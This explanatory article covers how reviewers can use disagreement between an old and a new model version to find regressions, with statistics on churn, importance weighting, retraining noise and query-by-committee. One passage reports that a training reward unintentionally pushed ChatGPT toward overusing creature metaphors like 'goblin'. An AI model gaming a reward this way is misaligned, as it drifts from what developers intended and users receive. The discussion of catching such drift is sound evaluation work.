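# Using disagreement between model versions to direct scarce human review

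## Two versions, one pool of inputs and a limited number of reviewers

Developers often replace AI models. They retrain a model on newer data, fine-tune it for another task or compress it to make it cheaper to run, and sometimes an outside supplier swaps the underlying model without notice. A new version can be better overall and still fail on cases the old one got right. Reviewers can find these cases by reading outputs, but they can read only a small fraction of what a widely used model produces, so someone has to choose which outputs they see.

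A team can choose which inputs to review by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and sending reviewers only those on which the outputs differ. The *baseline* is the version now in use, and the *candidate* is the version that may replace it. The *pool* is the set of unreviewed inputs on which the team runs both versions. An input belongs to the *disagreement set* if the two outputs differ and to the *agreement set* if they match. *Churn* is the share of the pool in the disagreement set, and the *review budget* is the number of inputs that reviewers can check.

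Practitioners were already working this way in 2016, when *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, described running two classifiers (models that assign each input to a category) on a billion unlabelled examples and labelling only the "diffs", the examples on which the two disagreed. If a small change to a model alters its output on 0.1% of inputs, a fixed test set of 10,000 examples contains only about ten affected examples, which is too few to judge the change by. A huge unlabelled pool supplies far more. Labelling them still costs money, and *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) lists human evaluation of the cases where the candidate and production models disagree as one reason such comparisons are expensive.

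### Four possible outcomes

Take a pool of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, each with one right answer. Any input falls into one of four cells.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 8,900 | 100 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 200 | 800 |

The baseline is right on 9,000 inputs and the candidate on 9,100, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. The versions disagree on 300 inputs, a churn of 3%. Of these, 200 are *wins*, where the candidate is better, and 100 are *losses*, where it is worse. Another 800 inputs are *shared faults*, on which both versions fail in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) write in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that agreement "conflates joint correctness with shared error". Without labels, reviewers cannot distinguish the 800 shared faults from the 8,900 inputs that both versions get right.

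For the question of which version is better, nobody needs to. When two outputs match, they earn the same mark, whether that mark is a pass or a fail, and the marks cancel when one subtracts one version's score from the other's:

candidate's accuracy − baseline's accuracy = (wins − losses) ÷ size of pool = (200 − 100) ÷ 10,000 = 1 percentage point

The 8,900 and the 800 do not appear in the sum. If all 800 shared faults turned out to be correct answers, both versions would gain eight points and the gap between them would stay at one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds an auditing procedure on this identity and estimates that, under realistic updates, the two versions agree on 80% to 99.9% of traffic. Labels bought for that traffic add nothing to the comparison.

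The same reasoning limits how much accuracy can change, even before anyone has reviewed any inputs. Accuracy can change only where outputs change, so if churn is 3%, the candidate's accuracy is within three percentage points of the baseline's. This holds as long as the score depends only on the output and the right answer. It fails, for instance, if the score also depends on the model's confidence, because two versions can give the same answer with different confidence.

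Losses can still do harm when gains outnumber them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies such losses in language models, calling them "negative flips", cases in which the old version was right and the new one is wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version of Alibaba's Qwen model gave the reference answer, the blue whale, but its successor answered the howler monkey. Average accuracy can rise even as such flips accumulate. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) considers settings where the stakes are higher. A lender's updated model may refuse an applicant whom the old one would have approved, and an updated clinical model may change a patient's treatment, even if each is more accurate on average than the model it replaced. A team that reviews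 the disagreements can identify the 100 losses and ask who bears them.

### What 300 reviews buy

Suppose the team can review 300 inputs. It can review either the whole disagreement set or 300 inputs drawn at random from the pool. On average, the team would find the following with each choice.

| | 300 disagreements | 300 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 200 | 6 |
| Losses | 100 | 3 |
| Shared faults | 0 | 24 |
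| Both right | 0 | 267 |

Reviewing the disagreements settles the comparison for this pool, 200 to 100. The random sample contains only about nine disagreements, and a six-to-three split could easily have gone the other way by chance. A team can use ordinary statistics to work out how many disagreements it needs. Disagreement review also finds more of the candidate's errors, 100 against 27, so it is the better choice even for a team that only wants mistakes to learn from.

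But the candidate makes 900 errors, and reviewers never see the other 800 because both versions agree on those inputs. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. Here it is 100 in 900, or 11%. The 300 reviews also leave the candidate's accuracy almost entirely open, since it could be anywhere from 2%, if both versions were wrong on all 9,700 agreements, to 99%, if both were right on all of them. The random sample is poor for comparing the versions, but it puts the candidate's accuracy near 91%, give or take about three points.

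How much stays hidden depends on how the two versions' errors overlap, which accuracy alone does not determine. Cormier and colleagues consider two extremes for the same accuracies, 90% and 91%. At one extreme, the candidate keeps everything the baseline got right and corrects a tenth of its errors, so churn is 1% and the candidate is right in every disagreement. At the other, the two versions never fail on the same input, and churn is 19%. Cormier and colleagues focus on how many labels it takes to prove an improvement, and for that purpose low churn is plainly good, since about ten labels suffice in the first case and nearly 1,000 are needed in the second.

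The ranking reverses when the goal is to find the candidate's faults, because lower churn leaves fewer of its errors among the disagreements. In a pool of 10,000 with 1% churn, reviewers would check 100 disagreements, find 100 wins and see none of the candidate's 900 errors. With 19% churn, there would be 1,900 disagreements, including all 900 errors.

### Better, or good enough

The *comparative question* is whether the candidate is better than the baseline. The *absolute question* is whether the candidate is good enough for its job, by a standard that does not depend on the baseline. If the job requires 95% accuracy, the candidate in the example is better than the baseline, but neither is accurate enough to use.

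Churn alone does not measure how accurate either model is. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives the simplest example, a fully deterministic training procedure run twice. The two resulting models agree on every input, so churn is zero however inaccurate they are.

If a team already knows how well the baseline performs, it can add the measured difference to get an absolute figure for the candidate. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, did this at the device maker Medtronic. The company's implanted heart monitors transmit a two-minute recording when they detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and a neural network then screens out false alarms. To test a candidate update of the network, the team ran both versions on 4,302 recordings. Experts judged only the 307 on which the versions disagreed,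 93% fewer than the full set. An earlier validation study had put the baseline's specificity (the share of false alarms that it correctly rejects) at 72.7%. The team used that figure and an assumed number of false alarms in the pool to calculate a specificity of 87.5% for the candidate.

Musgrove and colleagues then checked the result on 1,372 recordings from other patients, all labelled by experts. The candidate's specificity was 88.9%, which they reasonably note is close to their estimate. But the baseline's specificity was 81.4%, almost nine points above the value they had assumed. Had they started from 81.4%, the same 307 reviews would have put the candidate at about 96%. Because the patients differed, it is hard to know which baseline figure was right for the first set of recordings. More work on the 307 disagreements could not have settled this, because the accuracy of the absolute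 estimate depended on a baseline figure that came from elsewhere.

### How a regression comes to be shared

A *regression* is behaviour that is worse than in an earlier version, or worse than the standard set for the model. Every loss is a regression relative to the baseline. Only regressions that enter at the update under review always show up as disagreements, so a fault that both versions share may be a regression from an earlier update rather than a familiar weakness.

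In the example, the team sees 200 wins against 100 losses and approves the candidate, which becomes the new baseline. Its 900 errors now include those 100. Some months later, another candidate corrects 20 of them and repeats the other 80. The 20 appear as wins, but the 80 fall in the agreement set, where they look the same as correct answers even though the original model got them right. Reviewers had one good chance to catch them, at the update that introduced them, and a team with a budget of 50 reviews instead of 300 would have missed most of them even then. To find them now, someone has to compare the new candidate with the original model or check its outputs against a fixed standard.

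Small declines can also add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, borrow the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where quality can slide if regulators repeatedly accept a new drug that is not much worse than the last one. If each update may lower accuracy by half a percentage point, ten updates may lower it by five, though no single comparison shows a drop of more than half a point. One of the policies they simulated approves any change that passes a test against the currently approved version, at the same significance level each time. Under simple policies like this one, accuracy regularly crept downward. Policies that test candidates against the pool of previously approved versions, and that limit the rate of bad approvals over the whole series, controlled the decline without blocking many real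 improvements.

Balachandran's guarantee for such series limits the chance that any audit in the series wrongly certifies an update as within its tolerance. But even if every certificate is correct, each update can make the model slightly worse, and over a long series these losses can add up to a considerable decline.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because a reward in training unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. The company noticed, but the level did not look alarming. The overuse persisted in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. The versions did not fully agree, since the word became more common between releases, and a comparison of neighbouring versions would have picked up part of that growth. It would still have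 understated the problem, because the baseline in each later comparison already overused the word. Reviewers are also likely to let a single "goblin" in one answer pass.

### When both versions are wrong in different ways

With yes-or-no decisions, two versions that are both wrong always give the same answer. With more than two possible answers, the "both wrong" cell contains two kinds of input. If the versions give the same wrong answer, the input stays in the agreement set as a shared fault. If they give different wrong answers, it goes into the disagreement set but counts as neither a win nor a loss.

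*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes two rates: how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the yes-or-no example, the first rate is 800 in 1,100, or 73%, and the second must be 100%. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, two models that chose among those options at random would give the same wrong answer a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. If both versions got the same 800 questions wrong, they would disagree on about 533 of them at a rate of one third, and on 24 at a rate of 97%. Most updates are presumably closer to the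 Llama pair, since a candidate is usually built on its baseline.

Reviewers benefit from the visible cases only if someone asks them the right question. A reviewer who is asked only which of two outputs is better will pick one or call it a tie, without recording when both are wrong.

Free text adds a further complication because two versions rarely produce the same words. An exact text comparison would put nearly the whole pool in the disagreement set and save almost no work. It would also count two contract summaries as disagreeing if they were worded differently, even though they might give the same wrong date. Where a text contains a checkable answer, a team can compare that instead. Sheng and Lu, for example, extract the final number from a mathematical solution and run generated code against tests. Advice and essays contain no such answer, so someone must decide which differences count.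 Two answers that a loose rule treats as the same may still differ in quality, in which case their marks no longer cancel. For this reason, Balachandran's theory does not cover open-ended text that a judge has to score.

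## The statistics of reviewing only the differences

If a team reviews only some of the disagreements, the split between wins and losses may be due to chance. Even a full review covers only one pool of inputs, and the candidate will later receive new ones. The team therefore has to decide how lopsided the split must be before it counts as evidence.

Cormier and colleagues worked out these statistics for Google's practice of launching successive classifiers, each tested against the last. They treat each reviewed disagreement, which the new version either wins or loses, as an independent coin toss. The coin is fair if the two versions are equally good. A result counts as significant if a fair coin would produce at least that many wins less than 5% of the time.

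| Disagreements reviewed | Wins needed | Losses allowed | True win-loss ratio that gives a 95% chance of enough wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 59 | 41 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 4,917 | 1.07 |

The last column matters most for planning. If a candidate's true ratio is 59 wins to 41 losses, a sample of 100 disagreements will contain the required 59 wins only about half the time. For a 95% chance of reaching 59, the true ratio has to be almost two to one. The candidate with 200 wins and 100 losses in the pool of 10,000 is just above that ratio, so 100 reviews would very probably have shown that it was better.

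Cormier and colleagues estimate that confirming a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91% takes about ten labels with 1% churn and almost 1,000 with 19%. The second figure is optimistic, because at 19% churn the new version wins only ten of every 19 disagreements, or 52.6%. With 1,000 reviews, the team needs 527 wins and can expect 526, so it has roughly an even chance of detecting the improvement. For a 95% chance, it would need about 3,900 reviews.

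A short calculation shows where such numbers come from. The true share of wins exceeds one half by the accuracy gain divided by twice the churn. In a sample of n disagreements, the observed share varies around the true one with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ (2√n). For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of success, the excess has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, which gives

reviews needed ≈ 10.8 × (churn ÷ accuracy gain)²

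The approximation works when wins only slightly outnumber losses. If churn doubles and the gain stays the same, the team needs four times as many reviews. The coin-toss model also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but a hundred near-copies of one user's question are closer to one toss than to a hundred.

Because churn increases the number of reviews needed, Cormier and colleagues tried to train candidates that produce less of it. Their method uses a blend of the right labels and the old model's predictions, and weakens the labels on examples that the old model got wrong. For one type of classifier on a Twitter dataset, churn fell by 30% and the ratio of wins to losses rose from 1.35 to 1.77. The chance of proving the gain with 100 reviews rose from 42% to 87%. With another type of classifier on the same data, churn fell by 14%, but the win-loss ratio also fell, and the chance of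 proving the gain dropped from 42% to 16%. Lower churn helps the comparison only if the accuracy gain shrinks by a smaller proportion than churn does. Removing equal numbers of wins and losses meets this condition because it leaves the gain unchanged. When the researchers weakened the labels further, churn fell but so did the accuracy gain, presumably because the candidate kept more of the old model's mistakes.

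### Sampling unevenly and correcting for it

Cormier and colleagues assume that reviewers should look at disagreements. In *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012) instead let a team choose the probability of labeling each input, and ask which probabilities give the team the best chance of telling two models apart.

A model's *loss* on one input is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Its *risk* R is its average loss over the inputs it will meet, which here is simply its error rate. The team wants to know the difference in risk:

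Δ = R(baseline) − R(candidate)

On an input x with right answer y, δ(x, y) is the baseline's loss minus the candidate's. It is +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Δ is the average of δ, so the candidate is better if Δ is positive.

Ordinary random sampling draws each input with the probability p(x) with which it occurs in use. In a pool of 10,000, that is one in 10,000 for every input. Suppose the team draws with some other probability q(x), so that some kinds of input come up more often than they should. A plain average of the results would then be biased. To correct it, the team gives each labelled input the weight p(x)/q(x), so that an input drawn at ten times its natural rate counts for a tenth as much. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. The estimate is a weighted average:

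Δ̂ = Σ w(xᵢ) δ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ÷ Σ w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

As the number of labels grows, this estimate converges on the true Δ for any q that gives every input some chance of selection. A poor choice of q only makes the estimate noisier, so the team needs more labels.

To test whether the difference is real, the team divides Δ̂ by its standard error. If the versions are equally good, the result follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. If they differ, the result centres on √n × Δ ÷ σ, where n is the number of labels and σ measures how noisy each label's contribution is. The *power* of the test is the chance that it detects a real difference. The team cannot change Δ, and its budget fixes n, so it can raise the power only by choosing a q that makes σ small.

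Sawade and colleagues show that, for large samples,

σ² = Σ p(x)² v(x)² ÷ q(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs, and v(x)² is the expected value of (δ(x, y) − Δ)² over the possible right answers for x. The probabilities q(x) must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the best q, moving a sliver of probability from one input to another no longer reduces σ². That happens when p(x)²v(x)² ÷ q(x)² is the same for every input, and therefore

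q*(x) ∝ p(x) × v(x)

The team should favour inputs where the difference in loss is likely to lie far from its average.

### From the formula to the disagreement set

When outcomes are scored as right or wrong, δ is 0 on an agreement whatever the right answer is, so v(x) equals the size of Δ. On a disagreement between two yes-or-no outputs, δ is +1 or −1, so v(x) is close to 1 when Δ is small. If the candidate is one percentage point better, Δ is 0.01, and the team should be about 100 times as likely to draw any given disagreement as any given agreement.

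The formula uses Δ and the chance that a particular disagreement is a win, both of which are unknown before labelling begins. Sawade and colleagues estimate them from the probabilities that the two models assign to their answers, giving each model equal weight. The sampling then favours disagreements where the apparently better model has low confidence and the apparently worse one has high confidence.

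A team that does not trust those probabilities can treat both labels as equally likely. Every disagreement is then as likely to be a win as a loss, so the expected value of Δ is 0. With Δ = 0 in the formula, v(x) is 0 on every agreement and 1 on every disagreement. The optimal plan is therefore uniform random sampling from the disagreement set, which Google's engineers chose for practical reasons.

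The average of δ over the reviewed disagreements estimates the difference within the disagreement set only. To get the overall difference, the team has to multiply that average by churn, as Sawade (2013) explains in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*. If the candidate wins twice for every loss, the average is one third, and with 3% churn the candidate is one percentage point better overall.

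The saving also depends on churn, because the churn rate is the average share of a random sample on which the model versions disagree. For classification, Sawade and colleagues therefore put the labelling effort, relative to random sampling, at the size of the disagreement set divided by the size of the pool. At 19% churn, reviewing 3,900 disagreements gives about as much information as reviewing 20,500 random items. At 3% churn, the method needs 97% fewer labels.

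The original procedure can draw the same input twice, which matters in a small disagreement set. For example, 300 such draws from a set of 300 inputs would reach only about 190 different ones. Later estimators, including those that *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) builds on, allow for sampling without replacement.

When the outputs are numbers, such as predicted prices, two versions almost never match exactly, so there is no agreement set to skip. If the team measures error by squared distance from the right answer, the same derivation makes an input's chance of selection proportional to the gap between the two predictions when the right answers are very noisy, and to the square of that gap when they are hardly noisy.

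### What the experiments saved

The spam-filtering experiment comes closest to a real update. According to Sawade's thesis, one filter was trained on 5,000 messages received between June and October 2007, and the other on 5,000 from between December 2007 and April 2008. The comparison used mail that arrived after April 2008. Other experiments compared models that recognise handwritten digits, estimate the age of abalone or calculate the forces needed to move a robot arm.

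In each trial, the researchers used a sampling method to choose which items to label, then used those labels to pick the better model. They had labels for the whole pool, so they could check the answer, and they averaged the results over 5,000 repetitions. When they compared two models, their method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling to pick the better one equally reliably. Uniform sampling from the disagreements did almost as well as the full formula. With more than two models, the reduction was similar or slightly smaller, at about 70% for 13 systems that detect cars in photographs and 60% to 85% for sets of five numerical models.

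These percentages do not carry over directly to other updates. Under the classification rule, a saving of 70% to 90% corresponds to 10% to 30% churn, which is high for a routine update. Reviewing only the differences would save more labels on a smaller update, provided the pool is large enough to supply the disagreements.

Sawade and colleagues also checked the test for false alarms. They swapped the two models' predictions at random, so that neither model could be better on average, and counted how often the test still found a significant difference. The false-alarm rate stayed below the nominal significance level.

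That check was for a single test at the end, but a team may prefer to test after every label and stop once the result is significant. Sawade tried this with a limit of 800 labels. On the abalone task, the active method used 362 labels on average, compared with 545 for random sampling. It reached significance in 83% of trials, compared with 52%, and chose the wrong model in 0.65%, compared with 1.87%. But each extra test is another chance for a false alarm, and Sawade warns that the significance levels are no longer correct with repeated testing.

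*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that can be stopped at any time. The test tracks an imaginary gambler's capital, which starts at 1, grows when a human judge prefers the model the gambler bet on, and shrinks when the judge prefers the other. The same p/q weights correct for uneven sampling. If the model the gambler bet on is not better, the capital does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore check the capital after every judgment and stop once it reaches 20.

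The same researchers explain why the 2012 method does not transfer easily to language models. Finding where classifiers disagree takes almost no computation or human effort, but generating two long responses from language models may already take a lot of computation, and a person or program still has to judge how much they differ. Their method therefore uses another language model to predict, from the prompt and earlier comparisons, which response people will prefer, and chooses prompts based on those predictions. Bad predictions slow the test down but do not weaken its error guarantee. In their experiments, the method ranked a set of models using about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

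### Why the error rates stay unknown

A version's error rate has two parts:

error rate = churn × error rate on disagreements + (1 − churn) × error rate on agreements

The second part cancels from the difference, but reviews of disagreements give no information about it.

Importance weighting cannot make up for the unreviewed agreements. If q(x) is 0 for every agreement, the weight p(x)/q(x) divides by zero, and no reviewed input can stand in for those that the team never draws. The team can still estimate the difference between the versions, because every missing value of δ is known to be 0, but not either version's own error rate, because each missing loss could be 0 or 1. Giving agreements even a small chance of review makes both error rates estimable again, though perhaps not precisely.

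*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for language models scored by people or by a paid AI judge. When an original model is compared with its update, identical responses need no score. If the original model's own average score is also needed, every distinct response must be scored, so nothing is saved beyond the ordinary removal of duplicates.

To get enough identical responses, Zhang and colleagues link the two models' random choices. They draw a response from the original model and calculate how probable it is under each model. If it is at least as probable under the update, they use it as the update's response too. If it is only half as probable, they use it half the time and otherwise draw a replacement from responses that have become more probable. Each model still produces every response with its proper probability, but the two match as often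 as possible. On updates of two small models, skipping the matches removed 56% and 90% of the scoring left after removing duplicates.

Careful sampling helps less when a team is estimating one model's score than when it is comparing two models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports an average saving of 22.9% of labels compared with random sampling when estimating a single model's score. The tasks differ from those of Sawade and colleagues, so the gap between 23% and their 70% to 90% is only a rough guide. Sampling helps more in a comparison because the team knows in advance that most inputs contribute nothing, whereas any input might reveal an error when the team is estimating one model's score.

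### Disagreements that come from retraining alone

Two versions can disagree even if nobody meant to change anything. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* trained the same network repeatedly on the same images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a point of 94%, yet two runs disagreed on 5.7% of test images on average. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, disagreement was 15.2% at 76% accuracy.

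The researchers then held possible causes fixed one at a time, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. On ordinary processors, runs with nothing fixed differed on 8.0% of images. Giving every run the same starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, while only showing the images in the same order had almost no effect. With both fixed, the runs agreed on every image. On graphics processors, which most developers use for training, runs with both fixed still differed on 3.7% of images, because the hardware does not repeat its calculations exactly.

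Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can still disagree. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large five times per task, changing only the random seed. Average churn, the share of predictions that differ between two runs, ranged from about 2% on a large sentiment task to 32% on COPA, a small test of causal reasoning.

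Updates usually also bring new data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) imitated this by training pairs of chemistry models on different random resamples of the same training set. Across nine tasks, the accuracy of two such models differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while their predictions differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases.

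This background churn makes a real improvement harder to show. Suppose a deliberate change corrects errors on 1% of inputs and breaks nothing. Ten reviews would be enough to show the gain. If retraining adds churn on another 5.7% of inputs, split evenly between wins and losses, the disagreement set grows to 6.7% of the pool. By the formula above, the team needs nearly 500 reviews to show the same gain.

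A team can measure background churn by retraining the baseline without the intended change and comparing the copies. Churn well above that level is more likely to come from the change. The extra copy may also help predict which outputs are unstable. When Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test cases by how much the predictions moved in a single retraining, the top 30% contained between 58% and 100% of the cases whose predicted class flipped. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the inputs on which equally good models disagree often include most of those whose predictions flip in an update.

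These disagreements still matter, even when they come only from a different random seed, because they can determine whether an applicant gets a loan.

### Why low churn does not show low error

Churn and error are linked by a simple bound. If two versions give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement therefore uses up at least one error, and

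churn ≤ baseline's error rate + candidate's error rate

If two versions have error rates of 10% and 9%, churn between them can be at most 19%, which is the worst case that Cormier and colleagues consider. High churn is therefore evidence of error even before anyone labels an input. If two versions disagree on 30% of inputs, at least one has an error rate of 15% or more.

The bound gives no such information when churn is low, because both versions may be accurate or they may make the same mistakes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned models had an average error rate of 15.0% and disagreed on only 5.2% of questions. It follows from their figures that two runs gave the same wrong answer to 12.3% of the questions. Someone who reviewed every disagreement would have found less than a fifth of each run's errors.

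Some evidence suggests that churn can be a good guide to error under the right conditions. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and found that their rate of disagreement nearly equalled their error rate on new images, even when both had learned from the same training data. If this held generally, a team could estimate the error rate without labelling anything. The other retraining experiments had mixed results.

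| Task | Error rate | Churn between retrainings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.0% | 5.7% | *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 26.7% | 26.8% | *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.8% | 14.3% | *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 24.0% | 15.2% | *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* |
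| iNaturalist (species) | 39.0% | 27.0% | *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 15.0% | 5.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
| BACE (drug molecules) | 22.1% | 16.1% | Prastalo and Jablonka |

Churn and the error rate are almost identical on both CIFAR datasets and close on SVHN. On the other four tasks, churn is well below the error rate, so a team that relied on it would have thought its models were better than they were.

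Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, explain why the rule can fail. It depends on *calibration*, which means that when 80% of many retrained copies choose an answer, that answer is right 80% of the time. A second copy then agrees with the first as often as the first is right, so churn equals error. Kirsch and Gal show that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, and that checking it on a new dataset requires the labels that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

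Developers can also lower churn directly while barely reducing errors. In one ImageNet experiment, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* trained two networks side by side with a penalty for differing, and pushed each to be more confident. Churn between networks from separate runs of this procedure fell from 15.2% to 11.1%, while the error rate fell only from 24.0% to 23.4%. Building a candidate directly on its baseline ties the two even more closely, so low churn after such an update may show little more than that the candidate has stayed close to the baseline.

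## Asking for labels where a committee of models disagrees

The inputs on which models disagree may be good ones to label, even though low churn does not show that two models are right. Researchers have chosen inputs to label this way since the early 1990s, mostly to train a better model rather than to compare two finished ones.

A small set of labels rarely determines a single model. Many models fit all the labels collected so far and still differ on new inputs. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a method that trains several such models, the *committee*, and searches for an input on which half give one answer and half the other. A person labels that input, which rules out every model that gave the wrong answer. The method then retrains the committee with the new label and searches again.

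A simple example is a guessing game. A hidden threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and each label shows whether a chosen number is above or below it. After a few labels, the threshold must lie between the highest number known to be below it and the lowest known to be above it. Models that fit the labels can disagree only about numbers inside that interval, and a large committee splits evenly near the middle. A label there halves the interval, so ten labels shrink it to about a thousandth of its original length. Numbers chosen at random mostly fall outside the interval, where the answer is already known, so it would take about 2,000 of them to shrink the interval as far on average.

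Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for the perceptron, a simple classifier that divides inputs with a flat boundary. Error fell exponentially with the number of labels when a committee chose which inputs to label, but only in inverse proportion with random selection. Until there were more labels than adjustable weights in the model, however, a committee of two did about as well as random selection. As the models improve, they also disagree less often, so finding inputs to label takes longer.

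### What the theory promises

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two models. For each new input, the algorithm draws two models at random from all those that fit the labels so far. It discards the input if the two agree; otherwise it requests the label and rules out every model that gets the input wrong. It stops after a long unbroken run of agreements.

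If a share F of the models that fit the earlier labels answers yes, two models drawn independently from them disagree with probability 2F(1 − F). That is 50% when the models are evenly split, 18% when they are split 90 to 10, and 2% when they are split 99 to 1. Label requests therefore go mainly to inputs whose answers the earlier labels don't determine.

Freund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the number of inputs the algorithm must examine grows roughly with 1/error, while the number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/error. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% would take about 100 times as many inputs but only about twice as many labels.

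The conditions are strict. A fixed rule must determine every answer without noise, and the model must be able to represent that rule. The algorithm must start with roughly the right probabilities for the possible rules. Inputs must arrive independently at random, and each label must provide a minimum amount of information on average. Freund and colleagues proved that perceptrons meet this last condition when the inputs are spread almost evenly, but they left noisy labels as an open problem.

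The same assumptions justify the stopping rule. Given the labels, the true rule can be treated as another random draw from the models that fit them. A randomly drawn model therefore disagrees with the truth as often as it disagrees with a second draw, so a long run of agreements between draws is evidence of a low error rate. This reasoning does not carry over to a baseline and its candidate, because they are not random draws from the models that fit the labels.

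### Measuring a split vote

With more than two models, a committee can split to different degrees. Engelson and Dagan, in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* (1996), measured this with *vote entropy*. If V(c, x) of the k members give answer c to input x, then

D(x) = −(1 ÷ log k) × Σ (V(c, x) ÷ k) × log(V(c, x) ÷ k)

where the sum runs over the answers that received at least one vote. With four members, the possible values are as follows.

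| How the four votes fall | Vote entropy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 |

For example, with a vote of three to one, the sum is 0.81 in base-2 logarithms, and dividing by log 4 = 2 gives 0.41. With two members, vote entropy is either 0 or 1, so it only separates the agreement set from the disagreement set.

Engelson and Dagan applied the method to part-of-speech tagging, marking each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Their tagger used probabilities estimated from counts. They created each committee member by randomly shifting these estimates, with smaller shifts for estimates based on more data. If a word had appeared ten times, six of them as a noun, the typical shift was about 15 percentage points. After 1,000 appearances with the same share as a noun, it was about 1.5 points. Members therefore differed most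 where data was scarce, and they requested a label only if the difference changed the tags.

The tagger needed 98,000 labelled ambiguous words to tag 92.6% of ambiguous words correctly when it learned from every example in order. With committee selection it needed 18,000 to 25,000, roughly a quarter as many or fewer. A committee of two did about as well as one of five and searched slightly less text to find its examples.

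Engelson and Dagan also tried selecting the most contested examples from a large batch, instead of deciding on each example as it arrived. Accuracy improved with batch size up to a point and then fell. They suspect that large batches favour contested examples regardless of how common they are, so the tagger learns too much about rare cases.

### Why successive versions make a poor committee

The success of a two-member committee may not extend to a baseline and its candidate, because the candidate usually shares much of the baseline's training data, and often its weights. Committee members tend to disagree where the labels leave the answer open, whereas two versions disagree where the update happened to change the model.

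The algorithm of Freund and colleagues also draws a new pair of models for every input. Suppose that 30% of the models that fit the labels get a certain kind of question wrong. A new pair disagrees on such a question 42% of the time, so ten of these questions will almost certainly produce at least one request for a label. A fixed pair behaves the same way on all ten, so there is a 58% chance that the two models agree every time and nobody labels any of the questions, even if both models are wrong.

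### Choosing comparisons for reward models

Researchers can't list all the large neural networks that fit a set of labels, so they train a few copies, called an *ensemble*, and treat them as a sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used an ensemble to train simulated robots and Atari game players from human judgments. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers used these choices to train *reward models*, networks that predict which behaviour people will prefer.

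They trained three reward models on different random resamples of the comparisons. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to show people, and kept the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. If the models put the chance that people prefer the first clip at 10%, 50% and 90%, the variance is high. If all three put it at 50%, the variance is zero, although each model is as unsure as it can be.

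Christiano and colleagues found that random choice did better than this rule on some tasks, and they called their rule "a crude approximation". Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarise the same result by saying that the rule improved on random choice in around three quarters of the tasks.

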